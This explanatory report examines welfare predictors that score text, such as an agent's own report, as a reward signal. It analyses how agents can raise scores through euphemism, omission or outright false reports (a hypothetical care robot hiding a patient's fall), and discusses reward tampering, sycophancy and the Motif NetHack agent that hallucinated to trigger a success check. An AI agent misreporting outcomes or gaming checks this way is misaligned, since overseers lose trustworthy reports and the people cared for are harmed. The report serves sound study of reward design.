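# Welfare predictors that score descriptions instead of outcomes

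## How a welfare predictor turns text into a score

A welfare predictor is a model that reads a description of a situation and outputs a number for how good that situation is for the people in it. Researchers first built such models to find out how much ordinary human judgment about pleasure, pain and well-being a language model can learn. They are of practical interest because of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An agent that answers complaints or arranges medical appointments affects people in ways that nobody measures directly, but there is usually some text to score, often the agent's own report of what it did and what resulted. Developers can use a predictor's score for that report to compare agents or to train them.

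The score depends on the report, but the people concerned are affected by the world state, meaning what actually happened, whether or not anyone reported it. An agent may learn to earn high scores by producing good outcomes or by producing flattering reports, depending partly on how the predictor works.

### Rewards, policies and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called the policy. For a language model, the policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each possible response y to a text x, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. The reason a reward is high has no effect on training, so if a true sentence and a false one both earn 0.9, both become more likely to the same degree.

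Most of what people want from a language model doesn't come with a score that can serve as the reward, as a game does. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, treats defining a reward for generated text as an ill-posed problem. Developers usually get around this by using comparisons. As Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, raters mark which of several candidate responses they prefer, and training then makes responses like it more likely. Commonly, a reward model learns from the raters' choices to give every response a number, with higher numbers for preferred responses, and then replaces the raters during training. A welfare predictor can be a reward model of this sort, trained on judgments about which situation is better for the person in it.

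### The utilitarianism task of the ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgments. One of its five parts covers utilitarianism, the theory that only well-being matters in itself. For this part, the researchers asked about pleasantness because pleasure and pain are a large part of a person's well-being.

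Crowd workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, taking the view of a typical person from the United States. Seven other workers then ranked the scenarios again, in random order. The researchers kept a set of scenarios only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it, so four of the seven workers could be enough. About 23,000 pairs remained. In one pair, the better scenario is "I ate an apple since it looked tasty and sweet, but it was sour." The worse one replaces the apple with a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. Neither sentence mentions that detergent is poisonous, so a model must have learned that elsewhere.

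Hendrycks and colleagues took language models that had already learned from large amounts of text and trained them further to read one scenario s and output one number, U(s). No worker ever supplied such a number. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, and the researchers expected that workers would have trouble placing similar scenarios on a coarse scale. The comparisons alone drive the training, through this loss for each pair:

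loss = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s₁ is the scenario that the workers preferred. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that s₁ is the better one. If the model gives both scenarios the same score, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.05 if s₁ scores three points higher than s₂, and rises to 3.05 if it scores three points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so that U(s₁) is greater than U(s₂) as often as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the loss, and a score of zero does not mark a neutral situation.

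To test a model, the researchers had it score each scenario separately and counted how often the order of the scores matched the workers' ranking. They also assembled a "hard" test set by training two small language models on part of the data and keeping the held-out examples on which those models did worst. The 2020 results, in per cent of pairs, are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Test set | Hard test set |
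|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Averaged word vectors | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 73.7 | 64.8 |
| BERT-large | 74.6 | 49.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |

The method in the second row averages word vectors, which discards word order, but it still got two thirds of the ordinary test pairs right. A fair part of that test therefore depends on which words occur.

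The researchers trained the other models on the pairs, but only prompted GPT-3 to rate activities from 1 to 10. The prompt included a few invented examples, in which a walk in the park got a 7 and a walk in a parking lot got a 5.

### What the labels record

Two design decisions matter more than accuracy if anyone uses U as a reward. One is Hendrycks and colleagues' assumption that "all essential prediction-relevant information is contained in the scenario text". ETHICS counts breaking into a building as wrong because the text mentions no fire, even though a firefighter might have an excellent reason to do it.

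This rule is sensible for a benchmark, because a worker made the scenario up and there are no further facts for the text to leave out. When the text reports real events, applying the rule means assuming that the writer included everything that bears on how people fared. Nothing in U's training tests that assumption. U also has no reject option, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so it returns a utility even for a meaningless string of letters.

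The other decision concerns the labels, which are also judgments of text. Workers read two sentences, imagined being the person in each, and ranked the imagined experiences. Accuracy on the task is therefore agreement with those readers, who agree with one another less than the scores suggest. In *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) rebuilt the dataset in Japanese and measured agreement among workers with kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 for the well-being comparisons, against 0.59 to 0.78 for the other parts of the dataset. Takeshita and Rzepka think this is probably because each worker applied a personal conception of well-being. They then excluded the examples on which workers disagreed, so when GPT-4o, now an old model, matched 93.4% of the labels in a sample of the remainder, it was tested only on comparisons where the workers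 had already agreed.

The early models also took only short inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues cut the text off at 64 tokens, or about 50 English words. Accuracy on such short texts is weak evidence of how a predictor would handle an agent's account of a day's work.

### From score to reward

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested uses beyond testing, in which models with such knowledge might steer chatbots and eventually help restrain reinforcement learning agents. In *ValueNet*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a related function as a reward. It predicts values rather than welfare, estimating how a scenario bears on each of the ten basic human values, such as security or benevolence, in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

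The construction resembles that of ETHICS. The dataset holds 21,374 one-sentence scenarios. Four workers judged whether each scenario served a given value, went against it or had nothing to do with it, and the researchers kept the scenarios on which at least three agreed. They coded the answers as +1, −1 and 0 and called the result utility. They then trained a language model to output a number between −1 and 1 for each value. The best version picked the right label out of the three only 67% of the time.

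Qiu and colleagues used this model to train a chatbot with a persona, a short list of statements such as "I like to ski". For every sentence the chatbot generated, their program compared the sentence's value scores with those of each persona line and gave credit for the closest match. Repeated matches to the same line received less credit. The total credit was the reward, and a standard algorithm made high-reward sentences more likely. The trained chatbot was somewhat better at picking the right next utterance from a list of candidates. Its success rate rose from 20.2% to 21.0% with the original personas and from 15.8% to 18.8% with reworded ones.

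One of the example sentences is "I plan to ski this weekend". The chatbot can't ski, but the sentence is rewarded because it reads like something a person with those values would write, which is all a persona exercise requires. An agent that does things for people could be rewarded in the same way, and it would then also get credit for how its text reads rather than for what it did.

A milder use of the score is to re-rank an agent's candidate outputs. A companion paper from the same group, *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value* (2021), tested this in a fantasy text adventure. Another component proposed utterances or actions for a character, and the value model re-ranked the top three by how well they fitted the character's persona. In familiar settings, this raised accuracy at predicting the character's next action from 54.5% to 56.4%. Re-ranking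 doesn't change the policy, so the agent doesn't learn which phrasings the value model scores highly.

### Well-being in language model embeddings

Both of these predictors needed thousands of labelled examples. Later research suggests that much of the information was already in the language models. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to convert each ETHICS scenario into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. They then found the first principal component, the single direction along which the embeddings differ most. They used the labels only to determine which end of that direction was pleasant and where to set the threshold between pleasant and unpleasant.

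With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embedding model, this one direction put 73.9% of the test pairs in the right order, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large after training on the whole task. Using 300 directions raised the best figure to 81.84%, and Freire and colleagues cite 88% for GPT-4 with prompting alone. They note that the scenarios came from a dataset built to isolate differences in pleasantness, and that choosing such a dataset is already a form of supervision. Still, the finding makes it plausible that general language models encode, at least roughly, which descriptions are pleasant. *Representation Engineering* (2023) reports a similar pattern in models' internal activations, where a single component dominates the difference between high- and low-utility scenarios.

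A sense of what is pleasant for people is one thing, and a model's own ranking of outcomes is another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the latter. They had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They then fitted utilities by giving each outcome x a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), with

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

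where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close kin to the ETHICS loss, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one and the model's choices in place of the workers'. The fit improved with the size of the model, and a simple linear readout of the activations could recover the utilities. Some of them were troubling. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. A developer who wanted to read a welfare score straight out of a language model would have to make sure that it was not a score of this kind.

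The prompt in that experiment presents the options as observations and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, but the model still has only the sentence to judge from.

### What has replaced the early models

No direct successor to the ETHICS utility model seems to have become standard. Systems from 2025 and 2026 tend either to prompt a general-purpose language model for a judgment, much as the GPT-3 experiment did, or to train a reward model on user behavior.

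*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses prompted judges in a benchmark of 1,229 questions. Several language models, each given the persona of an expert in some field, grade answers on seven dimensions of flourishing, including finance, character and meaning. The scores are used to evaluate models, not to train them.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a policy on a prompted judgment. A language model plays a user with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the policy, the model reasons about how the reply would make that user feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. Training on 500 scenarios raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on an emotional support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much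 larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning steps that anyone can inspect. But the score can't be checked against a real person's mood. By default, the same language model also simulated the user in both training and the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect how well the policy learned to get high scores from that particular simulator.

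In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model on reactions from real users. The model takes a conversation and predicts whether the user will put a heart, called a "Love Reaction", on the chatbot's latest message. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to keep using the product, which is some evidence of satisfaction but hardly any of welfare. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the measured change in hearts.

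That correlation came from versions that had not been trained to earn hearts. When Han and colleagues trained on the predictor, the version that weighted it most heavily received 28% more hearts in live tests but became somewhat less helpful. Too much of this training also led the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users in the data often left a heart as they ended a conversation warmly.

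In these conversational systems, the user receives the text that the policy writes, and a comforting reply has at least some of its effect when the user reads it. A report, by contrast, describes effects that happen elsewhere. None of the reward systems described here scores an agent's account of what it did in the world.

Some newer work tries to measure more than the user's immediate reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces that single reaction with predictions of several user behaviours over several periods of time, which makes it easier to notice when a policy is gaming one of them. *RLHS* (2025) collects feedback after a simulation of the consequences. Users' satisfaction with a conventionally trained model dropped sharply once they had seen the outcomes. Other work uses no outside raters. In *Consistency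 Is Not Validity* (2026), a model judges its own moral arguments against one another and trains on the verdicts. The experiments show that this training can make the model's judgments more consistent without making them better.

Anderson and colleagues argue that existing approaches to alignment do not make long-term well-being a training target. They propose asking consenting users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would then train models to predict the eventual outcome from a partial transcript. The labels would come from the users themselves, after the consequences have begun to show. Anderson and colleagues concede that such follow-ups are hard to carry out and raise privacy problems.

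## The gap between an account and what happened

A predictor can score a report wrongly because it misjudges the text or because the text is a poor account of what happened. An agent can exploit either kind of error, but a better predictor helps only with the first and doesn't protect against a clear, well-written lie.

### Reading error and information error

Let s be the world state and W(s) the welfare of the people in it. Let d be a description and U(d) the predictor's score for it. The gap is U(d) − W(s), which is positive when the score is higher than the actual welfare.

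Splitting the gap takes one more quantity. Let m(d) be the average welfare over all the states in which d is literally true, with likelier states counting for more. This is the best estimate available to someone who believes d, knows how common the various outcomes are, and knows nothing else. Then

U(d) − W(s) = [U(d) − m(d)] + [m(d) − W(s)]

The reading error, U(d) − m(d), is the difference between the score and the welfare that a literal reading of the text gives reason to expect. The information error, m(d) − W(s), is the difference between that expected welfare and the welfare people actually had. This decomposition is new to this report. It is only an algebraic identity, so the two errors sum to U(d) − W(s) whatever the values are, because m(d) cancels.

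The subtraction makes sense only if U and W share a scale, but the ETHICS loss doesn't fix the zero point of U, so a developer would have to anchor the scores to situations of known welfare. The value of m(d) depends on how probable the various states are, so two people who disagree about those probabilities will divide the same gap differently. For a text that can't be true, such as a contradiction, m(d) is undefined.

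When an agent chooses between two reports of the same event, W(s) is the same for both and cancels out, so the agent's gain from switching is the difference between the two scores.

### A care robot's four reports

Suppose that a robot looks after Mrs. Hale, an elderly woman who lives alone, and that a welfare predictor scores the report it writes each evening. All the numbers in this example are invented. Mrs. Hale gets through 80% of days without a fall, and her welfare on those days is +2. On days with a fall it averages −5. Today she had a worse fall than usual, and her welfare is −6. The robot could send any of these reports:

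- Plain: "Mrs. Hale fell in the bathroom at nine and broke her wrist. She lay on the floor for forty minutes before help came."
- Euphemistic: "Mrs. Hale had an unplanned descent to the floor this morning."
- Selective: "I brought Mrs. Hale her tea at eight o'clock."
- False: "Mrs. Hale did not fall today."

| Report | U(d) | m(d) | Reading error | Information error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
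| Plain | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Euphemistic | −2 | −5 | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Selective | +2 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +6.6 | +8 |
| False | +2 | +2 | 0 | +8 | +8 |

The values of m(d) follow from the base rates. The plain report has enough detail to pick out days like today, so its value is −6. The euphemistic report is true on any day with a fall, mild or severe, so its value is −5. The robot brings tea every morning, so the selective report is true on all days, and its value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−5) = 0.6. The false report is true only on days without a fall, so its value is +2.

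The values of U(d) are assumptions about how a predictor might behave. A predictor trained like the ETHICS model, on scenarios that supposedly contain everything relevant, might give the tea report +2, because the day was pleasant if a cup of tea is all that happened.

Omission raises the score as much as lying does here. The tea report and the false report each score 8 points more than the plain one, although every sentence in the tea report is true. The predictor interpreted the false report correctly and gave it the score it would deserve if it were true.

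A predictor that read perfectly would give each report its m(d). The robot would then gain 1 point from the euphemism instead of 4, and 6.6 points from the omission instead of 8. It would still gain 8 from the lie, now the largest gain of the four. Better reading is useful, but in this example it mostly changes which kind of misreporting gains the robot the most points.

The euphemistic report softens the words and also leaves out the wrist fracture and the forty minutes on the floor. A version that softened only the words would keep every fact: "Mrs. Hale had an unplanned descent to the bathroom floor at nine and sustained a wrist fracture. She remained on the floor for forty minutes before assistance arrived." This version has the same m(d) as the plain report, so if a predictor scores it higher, the difference is reading error. Experiments are needed to find out whether real predictors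 do this.

Information error can occur without misconduct. If the robot sent the tea report every evening out of habit, the information error would be −1.4 on days without a fall and +5.6 on an average day with one. These errors cancel exactly when weighted by how often each kind of day occurs. The report would be uninformative, but it would not make Mrs. Hale's life look better than it is, apart from the predictor's own reading error of 1.4. Sending the tea report only after a fall introduces bias, because the information error then averages +5.6 over the days on which anyone receives that report. A reader also has to decide how to interpret the lack of information about everything else.

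### When two descriptions should score the same

The plain and euphemistic reports describe the same fall, so it may seem that they should get the same score. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a similar principle in decision theory, called invariance, which says that different representations of the same choice problem should lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman consider it so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it. Faced with conflicting evidence, some theorists had given up other axioms of rational choice, including transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). Tversky and Kahneman think theorists cannot also give up invariance, because a theory without it would no longer describe rational choice.

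The economist Kenneth Arrow used the logicians' term extensionality for the same idea. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), he explains that a person's choice should depend on the set of options and not on how anyone describes that set. If all prices and a consumer's income double, the description of the budget changes, but the consumer can still afford the same goods. Economists therefore assume that the consumer will buy the same things.

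People often violate the principle. Both papers rely on an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some participants read survival figures. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the period just after the operation, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same statistics as deaths, with 10 of the surgery patients dying at the start and none of the radiation patients. Among those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. Doctors were no less susceptible, and Arrow reports that the share of physicians who chose surgery fell from 84% to 50% when they read about deaths.

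The two versions are true in exactly the same states, so m(d) is the same for both. A welfare predictor should therefore give the same score to any two descriptions that are true in the same states, and any difference between their scores is reading error.

The robot's plain and euphemistic reports don't meet that condition, even though they describe the same event. "An unplanned descent to the floor" is also true of milder falls, so a predictor that read it faithfully would score it 1 point higher than the plain report. The predictor in the example scores it 4 points higher, but the difference in content justifies only 1 of those points. It would be a mistake to demand equal scores for every pair of texts about the same event, because the predictor would have to ignore how much each text conveys.

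Tversky and Kahneman discuss two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to convert every description into a standard form before evaluating it, such as by always stating survival rates. A developer could similarly standardize reports of falls by recording the time, the injury and the minutes spent on the floor. That would correct for soft wording, but it couldn't recover a fall that the report never mentioned. The other way is to evaluate options by their expected value. A predictor that always output m(d) would satisfy invariance because an average over states doesn't depend on how the states are described.

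How someone divides up an account can matter as well as the wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which is better in every case, with a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750. When the researchers presented the combined odds, everyone chose the better one. Similarly, a developer who scores a long report event by event and adds up the results may get a different answer from one who scores the whole report at once.

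### Choice of words as evidence

Invariance assumes that a description conveys nothing beyond its literal content. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that this is often false. A measuring cup with water up to the middle is both half full and half empty, but speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" therefore learns something about the cup's history. In another experiment, participants describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to mention the number of successes rather than failures if they had read that the team was impressive.

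McKenzie and colleagues conclude that two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being information equivalent. A speaker's choice between them may reveal what the speaker thinks, and a listener can reasonably react to that. Many ordinary people seem to agree. In one of their experiments, a doctor could say that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Participants saw a pie chart showing that the two descriptions were equivalent. Just over half still thought that being influenced by the doctor's wording would be in the patient's interest, and arguments for and against this view made no significant difference.

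On this view, there is some justification for a welfare predictor to respond to tone. If people in its training data tended to use gentle words for minor accidents, then gentle words are evidence of a minor accident, and a predictor that used this evidence would be more accurate on similar texts. Its predictions would differ from m(d), which accounts only for literal truth, and would be better as a result.

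But wording is only as reliable as the writer's habit of fitting it to what happened. McKenzie and colleagues point out that wording conveys nothing when experimenters assign it at random. Rewarding an agent for gentle wording should have a similar effect. If the agent learns to call every fall an "unplanned descent", the phrase will no longer indicate whether a fall was minor or serious. The predictor's sensitivity to tone, which was justified for descriptions by disinterested writers, then becomes a source of error that the agent can exploit.

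McKenzie and colleagues also question whether a rational person must have a complete ranking of options. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price. If a person has no ranking between two options, choosing different ones under different descriptions need not be a mistake. Welfare may well have such gaps, but a predictor's scores can't show them, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked. That is a reason not to give much weight to small differences in score. It does not apply to Mrs. Hale, since a day with a broken wrist is clearly worse than a day without one.

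### What counts as the same outcome

Some apparent violations of invariance disappear on a closer look at the outcomes. The philosopher John Broome discusses such cases in *Weighing Goods*, and Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice may answer that staying at home is two different outcomes, because he looks like a coward if he turns down the mountains to stay at home but not if he turns down Rome. When the two outcomes are listed separately, his preferences form a consistent order.

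But if this defence lets people divide outcomes however they like, any set of preferences can pass as consistent, and transitivity rules out nothing. Broome suggests two possible limits. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people divide outcomes freely but require them to be indifferent where no such difference exists.

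As Mamou presents it, Broome's argument restricts redescription, although defenders of framing effects sometimes use it for support. A new description can support a new evaluation only if it points to a difference worth caring about. "Mrs. Hale fell, and she knew that help was on its way" might meet this condition, because lying on the floor is less frightening for someone who expects help soon. "Unplanned descent" does not, because it names no feature of the event that "fell" leaves out.

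Philosophers disagree about how strict the test should be. James Dreier finds Broome's limits too tight and would accept Maurice's distinction if Maurice really cares about it. As evidence, Dreier would ask whether Maurice prefers staying at home when he could have gone to Rome over going mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. Mamou thinks this test picks out the wrong people. He imagines a Mauricette who makes the same circular choices because being in Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but her story doesn't imply the preference Dreier asks for. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that a description of the options captures what matters to the person, and that we need a separate theory to determine when it does. Anyone who builds a welfare predictor faces the same problem, because someone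 has to decide which facts a report must contain.

### Bermúdez's defence of framing

In *Frame It Again*, José Luis Bermúdez (2020) goes further than Broome. He argues that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same thing. He calls this pattern quasi-cyclical preferences. A person with such preferences prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under two frames.

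Bermúdez's main example in his later article *Against extensionality* (2022) is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that people base their preferences on reasons, and that some reasons are visible only within a particular frame. Someone who wants to do justice to a complicated situation should therefore look at it through several frames, and may end up with conflicting preferences. Bermúdez holds that these preferences are reasonable because they come from a reasonable way of thinking.

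Several critics accept that Agamemnon is torn but deny that he has preferences of this kind. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, argues that a person who deliberately and knowingly does one thing rather than another can still wish for or desire the other, but doesn't prefer it. Bermúdez cites later regret as a sign that both preferences persist, but Dohrn replies that a change of preference, or a conflict between desires, explains regret equally well. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that people who know that two frames describe the same outcome can't confine their preferences to the frames. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes.

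The objection about aspects seems to be the most useful one for scoring welfare. An operation can be painful and also save a patient's life, and we can recognise this without making two conflicting evaluations. A good description mentions both aspects, and the score should reflect both.

Even if Bermúdez is right, his argument does little to justify a predictor that scores soft wording higher. His decision-makers consider both frames and know that they describe the same outcome. A predictor receives only one description, chosen by the agent it is scoring. Its position is closer to that of the people in the laboratory experiments, who usually fail to notice that two descriptions are equivalent and often revise their choices when someone points it out. Bermúdez distinguishes those cases from the ones he defends.

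### Tampering, honest mistakes and sycophancy

Three other problems can look like the gap between an account and the world.

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. If the care robot changed the predictor's code, or overwrote a stored score of −6 with +2, the recorded reward would no longer be U(d), and the text of the report would not matter. If the robot instead writes a flattering report, securing the software does not help, because the predictor runs exactly as its developers built it.

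An honest mistake can produce the same gap as a lie. If the robot's sensors miss the fall and it reports in good faith that there was none, the score is still +2, the welfare is still −6 and the gap is still 8, because the definition compares the score with the outcome, whatever the robot intended. Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, so a robot that gets a high score because of a faulty sensor is rewarded for not noticing the fall. To assign blame or choose a repair, one also has to check what the robot's records contained. The problem is in the reporting if they show the fall and in the sensor if they don't.

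Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with their opinions. A chatbot that praises a bad poem is sycophantic, but it hasn't misreported an outcome. Sycophancy and misreporting overlap when the flattery is about results. If Mrs. Hale's son chose the new bathroom rail and the robot writes that it is working well when it isn't, the report pleases its reader and also misstates how safe she is. A report can also get an undeserved high score without pleasing anybody, if the predictor happens to score an odd phrase highly that no human reader would care about.

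### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

A well-known experiment tests the limits of the definition. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a difficult computer game about exploring a dungeon full of monsters. Part of the reward came from a method much like the welfare predictors described earlier. NetHack shows short messages about events, such as "The door opens." The researchers had the language model Llama 2 choose the preferable message from each of many pairs, then trained a reward model on those choices with essentially the same loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used. The reward model's only input was the message. The researchers reduced the reward for a message each time it recurred, to keep an agent from repeatedly earning the same reward.

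In one task, the agent also received 50 points from the game for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained on the combined reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but when the researchers examined their behavior, they found that the agents almost never left the first level.

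The agents had found another way to trigger the success check. An agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player in NetHack sees monsters as other characters, so the agent approached a monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The environment detected this nearby and marked the task complete.

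This example has a gap between the score and the world, since the environment awarded 50 points for an oracle who was several levels away. The decomposition applies if we treat the game's display as the description d and replace welfare with success at the task. The display showed the oracle nearby, and the check read it correctly, so the whole gap was information error, as with the robot's false report.

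But the agent wrote no report. The game produced the display according to its own rules, and the agent could influence it only by acting in the game. The agent also fooled the environment's own success check, which was ordinary code with no language model, rather than the text-based reward. The case is therefore not an example of a flattering account, and it is weak evidence about how agents behave when they can write whatever they like. It belongs to a broader group of cases in which a reward depends on how things appear. It counts as tampering only if the term includes corrupting the information a check receives, because the agent did not change the check's code.

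The text-based reward still contributed. Agents trained only on the environment's reward never discovered the trick, probably because they lacked the skills to survive long enough. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour when combined.

The researchers also tested a version of the task that counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained with Motif still did well, though they succeeded less often. Separately, the researchers kept the original success check and reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much. Agents trained on the resulting reward went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. Invariance would require two prompts with the same meaning to produce the same preferences between messages, but here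 a slight change of wording determined whether the agents learned to cheat.

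## When softer words raise the score

A euphemism replaces a plain expression with a milder one for the same event. If a welfare predictor scores the milder version higher, an agent can raise its score without changing what happened or writing anything false. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by swapping euphemisms into the texts a welfare predictor scores. The evidence comes from experiments on human readers and from models that rate sentiment, blame or life satisfaction.

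### Mild words and vague words

*A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism* (2021) quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of a euphemism as "a less distasteful word or phrase" that replaces something harsher. This definition is about tone, so the two expressions don't have to mean exactly the same thing. "Passed away" is true of the same people as "died", but "the guard neutralized the intruder" is true whether the guard killed him or talked him into leaving.

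A vague euphemism such as "neutralized" can therefore cause both reading error and information error, as the euphemistic report of Mrs. Hale's fall did. If replacing "died" with "passed away" raises the score, the entire rise is reading error.

*FEED PETs* (Lee, Shode and colleagues, 2023) classed only 408 of 1,383 euphemistic examples, about 30%, as vague, although linguists often describe euphemisms as vaguer than the words they replace. Six annotators with linguistic training paraphrased the euphemisms more directly, and a term counted as vague if their paraphrases differed. Paraphrases of "freedom fighters" ranged from "reformers" to "terrorists", while everyone turned "passed away" into "died" or "dead".

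That figure is rough because the annotators saw one example of each use of a term, and Lee and colleagues applied the result to all the others. The method also measures whether readers agree on an interpretation, not whether the euphemism leaves out information. Readers might all take "an unplanned descent to the floor" to mean a fall and still not know how bad the fall was. The share of euphemisms that lose some information could therefore be well above 30%.

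People also disagree about what counts as a euphemism. For *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022) had graduate students label 500 passages, and pairs of labellers agreed about 72% of the time. Some mild terms, such as "elderly", are now so common that many readers don't notice any softening, and other terms become offensive over time and need replacing. A developer who gave a predictor a list of euphemisms to penalize would have to keep updating the list.

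### Experiments with human readers

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 1,906 people in the United States. Participants read short statements that described an action with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. For example, Emily worked at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse". Participants rated actions more favorably when they read the agreeable term. They considered both kinds of statement largely truthful and rated people who used such terms as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars.

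In the fourth study of Walker's dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), some participants also received factual details about the event. These details reduced the effect of the wording but did not eliminate it, which suggests that vagueness caused part of the effect. Some meat processing plants don't slaughter animals, so a reader with no other information has a reason to judge the two statements differently. The remaining effect looks more like reading error, although the details may not have settled everything the milder words left open.

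These participants had little reason to be suspicious. Walker told Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, that the statements came from an unknown source, so readers couldn't consider the speaker's interests. An evaluator told that it is reading an agent's own report could be more careful.

Euphemisms may still sway people who are suspicious of companies. In *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'*, Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021) wrote six scenarios about ethical and unethical corporate conduct and gave some participants euphemistic versions and others plain ones. Participants judged unethical practices to be significantly less unethical when they read the euphemism, and most of the euphemisms also made people less willing to sign a petition against the practice. The euphemisms still worked on participants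 who thought that companies are hypocritical. Participants also rated ethical actions more favorably when they were described euphemistically.

Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, studied bribery and fraud in experiments with 3,081 participants in total. Euphemistic labels made the wrongdoing seem less severe, which made participants less inclined to punish it. Prompting participants to reinterpret the euphemisms as their plain equivalents reduced the effect but didn't remove it. People can apparently still rate wrongdoing too leniently when they know what a euphemism stands for, so telling an evaluator to translate soft language before scoring it may not fully correct the score.

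A smaller experiment gives an idea of the effect's size. Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, wrote 40 short stories in Russian, each with three possible key words. One named a violation plainly (such as "to lie"), one named it mildly ("to conceal"), and one described acceptable behavior. The 38 participants read all 120 versions in mixed order and rated the severity of each from 0 to 5. The averages were 4.09 for the plain versions, 3.61 for the euphemistic ones and 0.74 for the harmless ones. The euphemisms therefore lowered the average rating by about a seventh of the difference between the plain and harmless versions.

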